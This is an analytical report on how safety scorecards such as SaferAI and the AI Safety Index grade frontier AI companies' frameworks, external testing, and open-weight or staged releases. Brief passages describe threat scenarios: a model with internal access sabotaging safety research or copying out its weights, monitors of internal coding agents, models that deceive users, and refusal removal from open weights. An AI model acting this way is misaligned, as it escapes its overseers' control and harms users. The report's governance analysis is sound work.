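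The change in scope makes comparisons with the first ratings less reliable. Meta's rating rose from 14% to 22% between 2024 and July 2025, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). But Meta had published its framework in the meantime, and SaferAI had stopped counting other documents, so the rise is weak evidence of how Meta's safeguards changed.

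The top score of 34% is for a version of Anthropic's policy that has since been replaced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists version 3.0 from February 2026 and version 3.1 from April. The score covers neither version, so it does not reflect the removal of the company's unilateral pause commitments in version 3.0.

### The standard from aviation and nuclear power

SaferAI took its criteria from a 2025 framework by Siméon Campos and others that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI. Stelling and colleagues call the result an aspirational benchmark, not a description of what AI companies can currently achieve, so low scores were likely from the start.

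For a full score on risk tolerance, a company would have to state the greatest harm it will accept and how likely that harm may be, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. It would then have to show that its safeguards keep the risk below that level. Older industries developed their safety practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, whereas AI companies are writing about catastrophes that have not happened, involving models that may not exist yet. All twelve companies scored 0% for a fully numerical risk tolerance. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not say what probability of this it would accept.

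One argument for the demanding standard is that some harms from AI may be irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn from accidents. Another is that governments increasingly rely on these documents, and a regulator can do little with a promise to keep risk "acceptable" if the company never defines the word. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a framework, and California can fine developers for violating their own frameworks.

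A fixed standard also stays the same when other companies lower theirs. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. SaferAI marks such clauses down because if each company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standards can lead the rest to lower theirs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made the opposite case, that a company with fixed thresholds could be at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

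The main objection is that some criteria may require things nobody knows how to do. A company that copied the best published answer to every question would score only 28% on risk analysis, compared with 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues infer that companies have not adopted governance practices that banks and nuclear operators have used for years, while the methods for measuring risk from frontier AI may still need to be invented. The overall score does not distinguish between these two problems.

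Methods designed for equipment failure also fit misuse poorly. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of similar valves, but a jailbreak rate depends on who is trying and for how long, and attackers change their methods once they know what a filter blocks. A company that promised 99.9% resistance would have to specify which attacks it meant, and a new technique could make the figure out of date within weeks. SaferAI's preference for numbers is still useful because outsiders can check a stated rate for a stated test, but that rate offers less assurance than a similar number would in aviation.

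Some critics also think rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. If crossing a threshold triggers expensive safeguards, staff have a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible language may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but consider it a much bigger problem in one meant to hold the company to account.

Ambitious commitments may also be easier to write for companies far from the frontier. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers regarded as leading in capabilities. These companies may have found better practices, or they may face less pressure to carry out what they have written.

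The standard works better as a list of what is missing than as a grade. For deployment, the scores for defining safeguards and for proving they will work should be read separately. Any company can describe the safeguards it runs, so 50% for definition is a fair criticism. Proving in advance that those safeguards will stop attackers from using a future model is much harder, and 25% may be close to the best anyone can do now. A company that raised its definition score from 50% to 100% and stayed at 25% for proof would raise its deployment score from 40% to 70% without any scientific advance.

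### Letter grades and unscored comparison

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had proposed a different way to judge these documents before most of them existed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out seven criteria, each graded from A (gold standard) to F (substandard), and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. The criteria describe broad qualities such as robustness, whereas SaferAI looks for particular practices.

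The rubric comes with three suggested grading procedures. In a survey, experts would assign grades independently. In a Delphi study, they would grade in rounds, reading one another's reasons and revising their grades between rounds. In an audit, an outside party would examine the framework and assign the grades. A Delphi study would show how much informed people disagree and whether discussion narrows the gap. SaferAI's published scores can't show this because they include only the scores its team settled on.

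Scoring a framework on broad qualities leaves more to the grader's judgment. A grader who gives a framework a C for robustness may have noticed a flaw that no checklist anticipated, but the company may not learn from the grade which sentence to change. Stelling and colleagues make this criticism, and say they expect a framework that scores well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too. They did not test that expectation, and Alaga and colleagues proposed their rubric without applying it. The AI Safety Index has since given SaferAI's indicators to a panel of experts who assign letter grades, which in a way combines the two approaches.

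METR compares frameworks without scoring them or weighting their elements. It identifies nine common elements, counts how many policies contain each, and quotes the relevant passages from each company. The elements include capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting, and the timing of evaluations.

But policies that contain the same elements can differ widely in quality. METR finds deployment safeguards in all twelve policies, while SaferAI's scores for them range from 10% to 40%. METR also lists OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the nine companies whose policies cover when or how often to evaluate models. SaferAI gave all three 0% for evaluation frequency because it wanted a fixed schedule. Anthropic earned 100% on this measure for testing again after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective computing power,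 a measure of the resources used to train a model.

The printed passages make up for some of this. Readers can see, for example, that OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's "High" level requires a meaningful improvement in what a person with a scientific education could do with a known threat, or what an expert could do with a new one. Google DeepMind refers to help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" when given to people with low to medium resources. These differences determine when each company must have its deployment safeguards in place, and a percentage for how clearly it defined its thresholds would not show them.

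## How does the AI Safety Index arrive at a grade?

The Future of Life Institute gives seven experts a large file of evidence on each company's promises, practices and test results, and asks them for letter grades. Each expert decides how much any piece of evidence should count, whereas SaferAI uses a fixed formula to turn a company's written policy into a percentage.

### From evidence to a letter

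The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index covers Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). The Future of Life Institute chose them mainly based on how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, in April 2026 and whether the companies were still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

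The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model documentation, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and press reports. They also surveyed the companies for information that firms rarely publish, such as the terms on which outsiders test their models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded.

The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains:

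| Domain | Main subject | Indicators | Share of total per indicator, if weighed evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests of the flagship model for dangerous abilities | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current harms | Benchmark results, safeguards in use, incidents | 9 | 1.9% |
| Safety frameworks | Quality of the published policy | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI | 4 | 4.2% |
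| Governance and accountability | Company structure and whistleblowing | 4 | 4.2% |
| Information sharing | Disclosure, signed commitments, lobbying | 10 | 1.7% |

Reviewers get a grading sheet for each domain they cover, with the facts about all nine companies side by side under each indicator. They give each company one letter for the whole domain, from A+ to F. The sheets describe what each letter means. In risk assessment, for example, a C means partial assessments with little external input. The standards are absolute, so all nine companies could get an A or all could fail.

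The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the US university scale. An A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. If three reviewers gave a company B, C+ and C in one domain, its score there would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3, or 2.43.

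Every domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights. If reviewers weighted them equally, each of the four indicators in safety frameworks would count for 1/24 of the total, and each of the ten in information sharing for 1/60. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so that subject would make up 12.5% of the total. External testing before release would make up 2.8%, and a company that went from an F to an A on it would gain only 0.11 points overall (4.0 / 36). Reviewers can depart from these proportions, and nobody outside the panel knows how far they did.

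### The evidence on deployment and release

Under risk assessment, the sheets compare what each company tested its flagship model for before release and how hard it tried to bring out dangerous abilities. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all described tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. xAI described only the first two. The sheets had almost nothing for the other four companies.

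No company had run a human uplift trial on its current flagship model. These trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Anthropic had run them on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on its successor, Opus 4.7.

Another indicator covers bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak to get past its safeguards on all five of its biology questions. xAI's programme paid only for conventional security flaws, not for problems with model behaviour. The institute praises Meta for bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but the sheet its reviewers used describes Meta's programme as limited to privacy and security problems.

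The current harms sheet has four sets of benchmark results, including tests of how well models refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks. All four were blank for Meta's Muse Spark, so each reviewer had to decide how to treat the missing results. Reviewers also saw each company's record of serious incidents and whether it watermarks what its models produce. Google DeepMind embeds a detectable pattern in text and images, while OpenAI attaches removable metadata to images and doesn't watermark text. Publishing weights counts against a company on the domain's fine-tuning protection indicator but in its favor on the private hosting indicator.

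The index grades safety frameworks on SaferAI's four dimensions. The evidence for one of them, risk treatment, includes the safeguards each framework requires for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind, for example, requires a review of a model's safeguards before external deployment once the model reaches a capability threshold. Companies without their own framework still received a little credit for signing general safety commitments.

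The risk governance evidence shows who can approve a release:

- At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, and the chief executive has the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate.
- OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject.
- Meta leaves the decision to its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk.
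- Google DeepMind refers to an "appropriate governance function" without specifying which body has the last word.
- xAI names nobody.

Anthropic's policy also allows the company to justify a release partly by comparing its risks with those of its competitors. If that comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve. The index's method lets reviewers read this provision as either an extra check or an escape clause, and those who see it as an extra check would presumably grade it higher.

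### Testing by outsiders before release

For external testing, the Future of Life Institute asks how much the testers covered, how deep their access went and how independent they were. Independence includes whether testers could choose their own methods and publish what they found. Reviewers saw the following evidence on the four companies that had disclosed such tests of their flagship models:

| Company and model | Outside testers | Access | Publication of findings |
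|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, the British and American government institutes, and others | A version without refusal training or filters | Testers, after OpenAI's review; OpenAI also prints excerpts and summaries |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased versions, with full reasoning visible in the alignment tests | Testers, after Anthropic's review; Anthropic also prints a summary |
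| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | A version with the relevant filters switched off | Google DeepMind's own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | A version without refusal training or filters | Terms not disclosed |

Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 didn't specify any, and the institute found no public mention of it at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral.

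The differences in access affect what a test can show. Google DeepMind's testers worked without filters, but the model still had its refusal training, which could hide dangerous abilities. Testers at OpenAI and Meta had versions trained only to be helpful. OpenAI also gave the UK institute prototype safeguards and the design of its monitoring system, which would help testers find weaknesses that might take an ordinary attacker much longer to find.

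OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their testers' longest period of continuous access was between two and three weeks. Both also capped testers' queries, though at a higher level than for ordinary customers. A clean result therefore means that skilled people found no serious problem within those limits, but a determined attacker can spend longer looking once the model is public.

The survey asked about financial ties, control over the tester and commercial dependence. OpenAI listed the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it, but METR had not directly evaluated GPT-5.5. By OpenAI's account, the government institutes were therefore the only outside evaluators of that model clearly free of such ties. OpenAI offers to pay its testers, and Google DeepMind pays its testers. Both say payment never depends on the findings.

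A test can still have value when the company being tested pays for it, since companies also pay for their own financial audits. Control over publication is a bigger concern. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish results from the period before release, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in the model card. METR said that OpenAI's redactions to an earlier report had not changed its conclusions. That is reassuring about one report, but if redactions did change the conclusions of another, a tester whose contract forbids publication couldn't easily warn the public.

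None of the nine companies had asked independent experts to check its own safety evaluations. The index lists all of them as "Not Mentioned" on this indicator, which is separate from external testing. External testers run their own experiments on a model, while a reviewer would check whether the company's experiments were sound and its interpretation of the results was fair. Without such reviews, the panel had to take most internal results on trust. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

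### Internal use before outside tests finish

A company can deploy a model internally before releasing it, so the survey included a question about whether outside tests finished before or after broad internal deployment, meaning that many teams could use the model for their normal work.

OpenAI answered that outside testers finished after the model was already in wide use inside the company. The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before it uses a model widely in-house.

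The order matters little for misuse by strangers, who can't reach the model yet, but much more for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. A model with access to the company's code could sabotage safety research or copy its weights elsewhere before any customer had used it. OpenAI made much the same argument in its survey answers, writing that strong hacking ability removes one obstacle to such behaviour. It rated GPT-5.5 "High" in that area.

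OpenAI had other protections during this period. It said that a separate model monitors its internal coding agents, reads their full conversations and reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Its own tests had also found no evidence that GPT-5.5 had the tendencies or long-range autonomy needed for successful sabotage. But OpenAI designed and ran both the monitoring and the tests, and outsiders had not finished checking its conclusion when broad internal use began.

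The institute calls OpenAI the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal deployment, but the survey answers it published include one from Meta saying that its external tests finished before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify the order. They therefore avoided the public recommendation that OpenAI received for disclosing its practice, though their own practice may have been the same or worse. A scorecard that relies on voluntary disclosure needs to treat a missing answer at least as harshly as an unwelcome one, or companies will learn not to answer. The single letter grade for the whole domain doesn't show whether these reviewers did so.

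The existential safety domain also has an indicator for internal deployment, which assesses controls that detect and prevent misaligned behaviour during internal use. With even weights, it would carry 4.2% of the total, more than external testing. The survey questions on this covered whether companies log what their staff do with a model, restrict access to versions without refusal training, and monitor models for attempts at unexpected actions. The institute credits Z.ai with some meaningful measures here, though Z.ai failed the domain.

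### The Summer 2026 grades

The next table gives the published results. The "From letters" column is a recalculation that converts each company's six published letter grades to numbers and averages them.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | From letters | Reported score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
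| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 | F |
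| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 | F |

Recalculating Anthropic's score from its letter grades gives (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6, or 2.55, while the institute reports 2.66. Some difference is expected because the institute averages the unrounded domain scores. But ordinary rounding would raise some companies' scores and lower others, and all nine reported scores are higher than the letter grades give.

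The most likely explanation is that the institute rounds domain scores down when it converts them to letters. A score of 2.6 would appear as a C+ (2.3) because it falls short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, even though it is much closer to a B-. Meta's reported score of 1.32 rules out rounding to the nearest letter, because the domain scores behind its six letters would then average at most 1.26. Rounding down fits the results of all nine companies.

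The overall grades are also rounded down. Anthropic's 2.66 is almost a B-, but the institute gives it a C+. Rounding to the nearest letter would have raised the overall grades of six of the nine companies. One of the institute's main findings is that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given two of them, xAI and DeepSeek, a D-, and only Mistral would have failed. Neither rule is wrong, but the numerical scores are a better guide than the letters because they don't depend on which rule is used.

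OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. Its grade is a C in the institute's table and in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, but a C+ in the text introducing the institute's results. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI from C+ to B-, its overall score would rise by 0.4 / 18, or about 0.02, which is roughly what it needed. A change that small could also reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba, but Anthropic would still be first and Meta fourth.

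Information sharing was the best domain for each of the top three companies, and existential safety was the worst. The plain average gives equal weight to Anthropic's B+ in information sharing and its D+ in existential safety, which covers preparing to control systems that might surpass people. Disclosure also helps a company's grades in the other domains, since the institute says it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

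### Expert judgement in place of fixed weights

xAI's grade for current harms is a good argument for leaving the weights to experts. On three of the four benchmark sets, Grok 4.3 had the same average as Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on the fourth it did better. Yet Google DeepMind received a C and xAI an F. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that Grok had mass-produced sexualised images of real people, including children. According to research cited in the grading sheets, it made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks.

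With equal weights, incidents would have had little effect on the domain grade. They are one of nine indicators in the domain, so dropping from an A to an F on that indicator would lower a company's score by 0.44 points, not much more than the gap between a C+ and a B-. A scheme could give incidents a larger fixed weight, but its designers would have to guess in advance how bad the worst incident might be, whereas an expert can respond to what happened.

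Experts can also notice when a company's conduct doesn't match its policy. Reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked down the company's governance because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. SaferAI's method could not take that into account.

The drawback is that the weights are hidden. A company that wants a better risk assessment grade can read the reviewers' recommendations, but it can't tell whether more outside testers or a human uplift trial would raise its grade more. Meta used eight outside organisations and received a D+, although the description of a D includes "no external review". The panel may have thought that the testers lacked independence, or it may have given more weight to other weaknesses. Anthropic received the same C+ as OpenAI despite what one reviewer called a "minimal external footprint". These grades are defensible on the evidence,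 but outsiders can't work out how the panel reached them.

The institute also keeps individual grades confidential. A domain score of 2.0 could mean that three reviewers all gave a C, or that they gave a B, a C and a D. The grade is fairly solid if they agreed, but could easily change with a different panel if they didn't. The White House study, by contrast, reported how often its two scorers agreed. The institute says OpenAI leads in risk assessment, but its published letter grades put OpenAI level with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Without the domain scores, readers can't tell whether the lead is large or trivial.

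Different reviewers also grade different domains. If the reviewers for existential safety are stricter than those for information sharing, the gap between the two grades partly reflects that difference in strictness. This matters less when comparing companies within one domain, provided the same reviewers graded every company.

Discretion also gives the reviewers' own views more influence. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. People who are deeply concerned about a technology can still judge its safety, and people with no view on the subject would probably know too little to grade it. But experts dispute some of the reasoning. One reviewer considered research into models' internal workings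 inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another expert might value the same research highly, and no rule limits how far either opinion can move a grade.

The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent. It could ease that tension, and keep the judgement that makes its grades useful, by disclosing more about how reviewers graded. For each domain, it could publish the unrounded score, the number of reviewers and the range of their grades. Leaving out names would preserve the confidentiality that may help reviewers to be frank. The institute could also ask reviewers which indicators influenced them most, so that a company with a C+ would know whether its outside testing had helped.

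## Should the way a model is released gain or lose points?

Scorers disagree about whether a company that publishes a model's weights should lose points compared with one that releases an equally capable and equally well-tested model through an API. Few of their criteria cover releasing a model slowly or holding it back.

### The 2024 argument over open weights

The original AI Lab Watch asked companies to keep their best models private or behind an API, or to name a risk-assessment result that would make them stop publishing weights. In the launch discussion, one critic said the deployment category seemed to penalize open weights and needed a clearer label if that was its purpose. The critic found the penalty odd because publishing weights was not clearly harmful at the time. The site also described Meta as releasing all its weights, although Meta held back many image and video models because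 of deepfakes.

A second reader, who had given Stein-Perlman feedback before the launch, first thought this complaint was wrong but agreed with it after rereading the criteria. Even a developer that named a stopping point would lose points for lacking safeguards, such as identity checks, that it could not impose on downloaded copies. The criteria also called for those safeguards to be in place already, even for models that posed little risk. This reader thought Meta would be right to publish the weights of Llama 3 70B as part of a good overall policy, but the company would have lost points for doing so.

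Stein-Perlman agreed this was a flaw. He noticed that parts of his site said the criteria required companies to keep weights private, which contradicted the first criterion. He had not put much effort into the point because he doubted fixing it would change any company's score.

The second reader suggested giving full credit to a company with a credible plan to add safeguards once its models became dangerous. For open weights, that would mean crediting a risk threshold above which the company would stop publishing them. One problem raised in the discussion was that a company could then earn points by stating its intentions. One participant said this should not be enough for security, where a company should have to show that its protections work, for example by running a server that well-funded professional attackers fail to break into. Stein-Perlman considered asking companies to demonstrate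 that they could add a safeguard, but thought a responsible company might reasonably not be ready to do so yet.

He also wondered whether a company should get full points for a risky release if it argued that the benefit of alerting people to the danger outweighed the risk. A perfectly responsible company might conceivably do this, he said, but a scorecard that allowed for every such case would be harder to read.

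A promise to stop publishing weights needs stricter terms than a promise to add identity checks. A company can add identity checks when it discovers that a hosted model is dangerous, but a threshold for withholding weights only works if the company applies it before release. The company also has to test the model with the changes an attacker would make, since attackers may remove its refusal training within a week of release.

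OpenAI did some of this for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how the company delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests and fine-tuned the model under controlled conditions to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI released the model after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, whether open or hosted.

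Transformer calls this standard a moving target. Suppose a company may publish any model that gives attackers up to 5% more help than the best one already available. After ten such releases, attackers could have 63% more help than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though no single release broke the rule. A threshold therefore deserves credit only if it sets a fixed limit on what the model can do and the company publishes both the threshold and the test results.

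### Opposite marks for the same release

The AI Safety Index has two indicators on open weights, both in its current harms domain. The first covers whether users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning. In it, the Future of Life Institute warns that published weights let malicious people create uncensored versions. The second covers user privacy, and half of it concerns whether customers can run the company's frontier model on their own systems. A company that publishes its best model's weights does badly on the first indicator and well on the second.

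The Summer 2026 grading sheets gave reviewers this information:

| Company | Frontier weights, in the fine-tuning table | Available for private hosting, in the privacy table |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected | No |
| OpenAI | Protected | No, only less powerful models |
| Google DeepMind | Protected | No, only less powerful models |
| Meta | Protected | Yes |
| xAI | Protected | No, only less powerful models |
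| DeepSeek | Published | Yes |
| Z.ai | Published | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Protected | No, only less powerful models |
| Mistral | Published | No answer |

The tables are inconsistent about Meta. Its flagship, Muse Spark, is a hosted model, so customers can't run it privately. Mistral publishes its frontier weights, so it should have a "Yes" for private hosting, but that row has eight answers for nine companies, and none appears to be Mistral's.

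Both errors probably come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 sheets. Meta's flagship was then Llama 4 Maverick, which had open weights, and the two tables agreed. Mistral was not yet in the index. The private-hosting row had the same eight answers in the same order as in the new edition, so the institute seems to have copied it without updating Meta's answer or adding Mistral.

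The effect on the scores is small but might not be zero. If reviewers weighted everything evenly, private hosting would make up 1/108 of the total, and moving from an A to an F on it would lower a company's score by about 0.04 points. Meta's overall score was 1.32, and a D+ starts at 1.3, so correcting the entry could have lowered Meta to a D if reviewers accepted the table as written. Mistral would have stayed last even with an extra 0.04 points.

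The sheets' descriptions of smaller open models also changed. The Winter 2025 sheets noted that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma had no tamper-resistant safeguards. The Summer sheet repeats that remark for six other companies' open models but drops it for these two, and mentions no new protection. According to Transformer, hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss, altered to remove its refusals, have appeared since its release.

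"Frontier" in these tables seems to mean a company's own best model. Mistral therefore has a mark against it for publishing Mistral Large 3, while OpenAI could publish an equally capable model and have the sheet list it as "non-frontier". That distinction makes little sense for judging the risk of misuse, which depends on what the published model can do, whether or not its developer has a better one.

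A scorecard can reasonably give the same release opposite marks. A clinic that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep patient records away from the developer, but someone else can download the same model and remove its refusals. Averaging the two marks is a problem because it lets better privacy for the clinic offset easier misuse by a stranger. With even weights, fine-tuning protection would count twice as much as private hosting. Nobody seems to have chosen that ratio, which follows from the number of indicators and sub-indicators the institute put in the domain.

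### What open weights add to the danger

The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, set out the main benefits and risks of open models in a 2024 report. Open weights reduce the market power of a few large developers, let less wealthy organisations take part in AI research and let people use a model without sharing their data. They could also harm national security, safety and civil rights through misuse or a lack of accountability.

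Hosted models have weaknesses too, but NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of the same report, notes that the company's remedies for them do not reliably work once the weights are public. Attackers can also use an open model to find ways to attack hosted ones, because the two may share weaknesses and the open one is easier to experiment on.

Open models had mixed results compared with hosted ones on the benchmarks in the Summer 2026 index, which tested models as their developers released them. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, the three companies with open flagships scored 0.47 (Mistral), 0.68 (DeepSeek) and 0.80 (Z.ai) out of 1, while the five hosted models with results scored between 0.87 and 0.99. But on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies, Z.ai had the highest score, 0.94.

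Z.ai's score of 0.94 applies only to unaltered copies of its model. Everyone who uses a hosted model gets roughly the version that was tested, apart from any filters the company adds or removes. People who download an open model can remove its refusals, and those planning serious harm are the most likely to do so. A scorecard that treats hosted and open models' scores alike therefore gives open models too much credit for their safety training.

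Defenders of open weights reply that a release matters only for what it adds to the help people can already get. The index also has some evidence for this. One of its tests uses virology questions that experts think a model should refuse, where 100 is the worst score. Google DeepMind's hosted Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5, about the same as DeepSeek and Mistral (both 100) and Z.ai (98.4). Someone with such questions might gain little by downloading weights when Gemini would answer too. However, Google could still add a filter for every user, which Mistral can't do for copies people have already downloaded.

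Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, finds that open-weight models are more competitive than ever. Releasing another ordinary open model therefore matters less, because people already have good alternatives. The same trend increases the importance of the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold, because people couldn't yet download a comparable one.

Another benefit of open weights is outside scrutiny. Stanford HAI reports that frontier companies are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm developers' results. A researcher with the weights can look for flaws without a query limit and publish the findings without the company's permission. Open weights earn no credit for this under the index's external testing indicator, which covers only tests before release. The indicator for supporting outside safety research does include model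 access, so a reviewer could reward open weights there, though the penalty is in a different domain.

The 2025 version of AI Lab Watch also rewarded companies for giving outside researchers access. It counted this under "boosting safety research," the category in which Meta and DeepSeek each scored highest.

In the White House study, Wang and colleagues gave Meta 0% for protecting model weights because they found no adequate public evidence of the practices being scored. The promise covers unreleased weights, and its three indicators concern cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting staff access. Meta could have documented these practices while continuing to publish Llama, so the score was not a penalty for open release. Ten other companies, including Apple and Adobe, also scored 0%, and the average was only 17%.

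### Criteria that depend on the release

The Partnership on AI's guidance has no scores, and it adapts its advice to the release to avoid asking for impossible safeguards. A developer selects one of three levels of model capability and one of four types of release, and gets a list of practices for that combination. For a specialised model with open weights, the minimum includes building in safety features that users can't easily remove, where feasible. The guidance also recommends testing whether further training could defeat those features, and monitoring public feedback where people share models.

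This would answer the complaint about AI Lab Watch, but it creates a new problem if a scorer turns the lists into percentages. Suppose a scheme has five safeguards, and a hosted model can use all five but an open-weight model can use only one. A hosted developer with four of them scores 80%. An open-weight developer with the one available to it scores 100%, even though its model has less protection and its own decision to publish the weights ruled out the other four.

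Capability is a better basis for the scoring rule. If a model can't give meaningful help with a catastrophe, a scorer can leave out the safeguards that open weights make impossible, so publishing the weights loses no points. If the model can give such help, the scorer should deduct points for every missing safeguard, whatever the reason. This is close to the fix from the 2024 discussion, except that the company's test results determine which rule applies. A scorer would have to apply the stricter rule to any developer that has not tested an altered version of its model.

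Cases near the line would still be hard to judge, and the scorer would have to trust tests that companies mostly run themselves. Stelling and colleagues leave the question out, so a company loses no points if it describes excellent deployment safeguards for its hosted product but publishes a similar model without them.

### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the standard example of a staged release. *Staged release* quotes OpenAI's figures for the size of each version in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The company published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In May it also published sample outputs from all four versions, two of which were still unreleased, to help train people and software to recognise machine-written text.

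OpenAI therefore used the delay to prepare others for the full model, which was about 12 times as large as the first one. It could have stopped after any stage if it had seen serious misuse, but it could not take back the weights it had already published.

For hosted models, *Staged release* lists three forms that staging can take:

- The company releases a weaker version before the full model.
- It gives access to a small number of users first.
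- It leaves out some functions or uses at first, such as fine-tuning and plugins.

A yes-or-no criterion for staged release would be nearly worthless, because a company that spent three months watching 50 vetted testers would earn the same point as one that gave its paying subscribers access a week early for marketing reasons. A useful criterion would cover who gets early access and for how long, what the company looks for in that time, and what finding would make it stop the release or return to an earlier stage.

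Some conditions are also hard to enforce. Stein-Perlman tentatively asked companies to hold back fine-tuning and powerful scaffolding at first. A reader objected that users normally build scaffolding themselves, so a company would struggle to prevent it or even define it. Others replied that a company could keep its own, better scaffolding private for a while, or use rate limits and monitoring to prevent some kinds. One of them added that staged release also means not publishing the weights immediately, and called this one of the critical issues.

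Stein-Perlman doubted the value of staging in April 2024 because most new models were only slightly better than existing ones. But he added that staging would become more important once a small advance in capability could enable catastrophic misuse. That condition largely applied by August 2025, when four leading companies had made the admissions about biological weapons that he described in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Yet AI Lab Watch's category descriptions, which he had rewritten that spring, don't mention staging.

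### When a company holds a model back

Anthropic's Mythos was a much larger step than the releases Stein-Perlman had in mind. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in 2026, and in June it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards.

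Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 under an export-control directive, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. A scorer would have to separate these government restrictions from the companies' own decisions. Anthropic could earn credit for limiting access to Mythos, but not for a suspension the government imposed.

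A company might also hold a model back because of how the model behaves. For example, a developer might cancel a release shortly beforehand because it finds that the new model deceives users more often than the last one did.

Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, said in July 2026 that companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The Future of Life Institute published his comment with the grades. If he is right, graders have even more reason to take note when a company cancels a release.

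None of the main safety schemes has a criterion specifically for either decision. The nearest ones are these:

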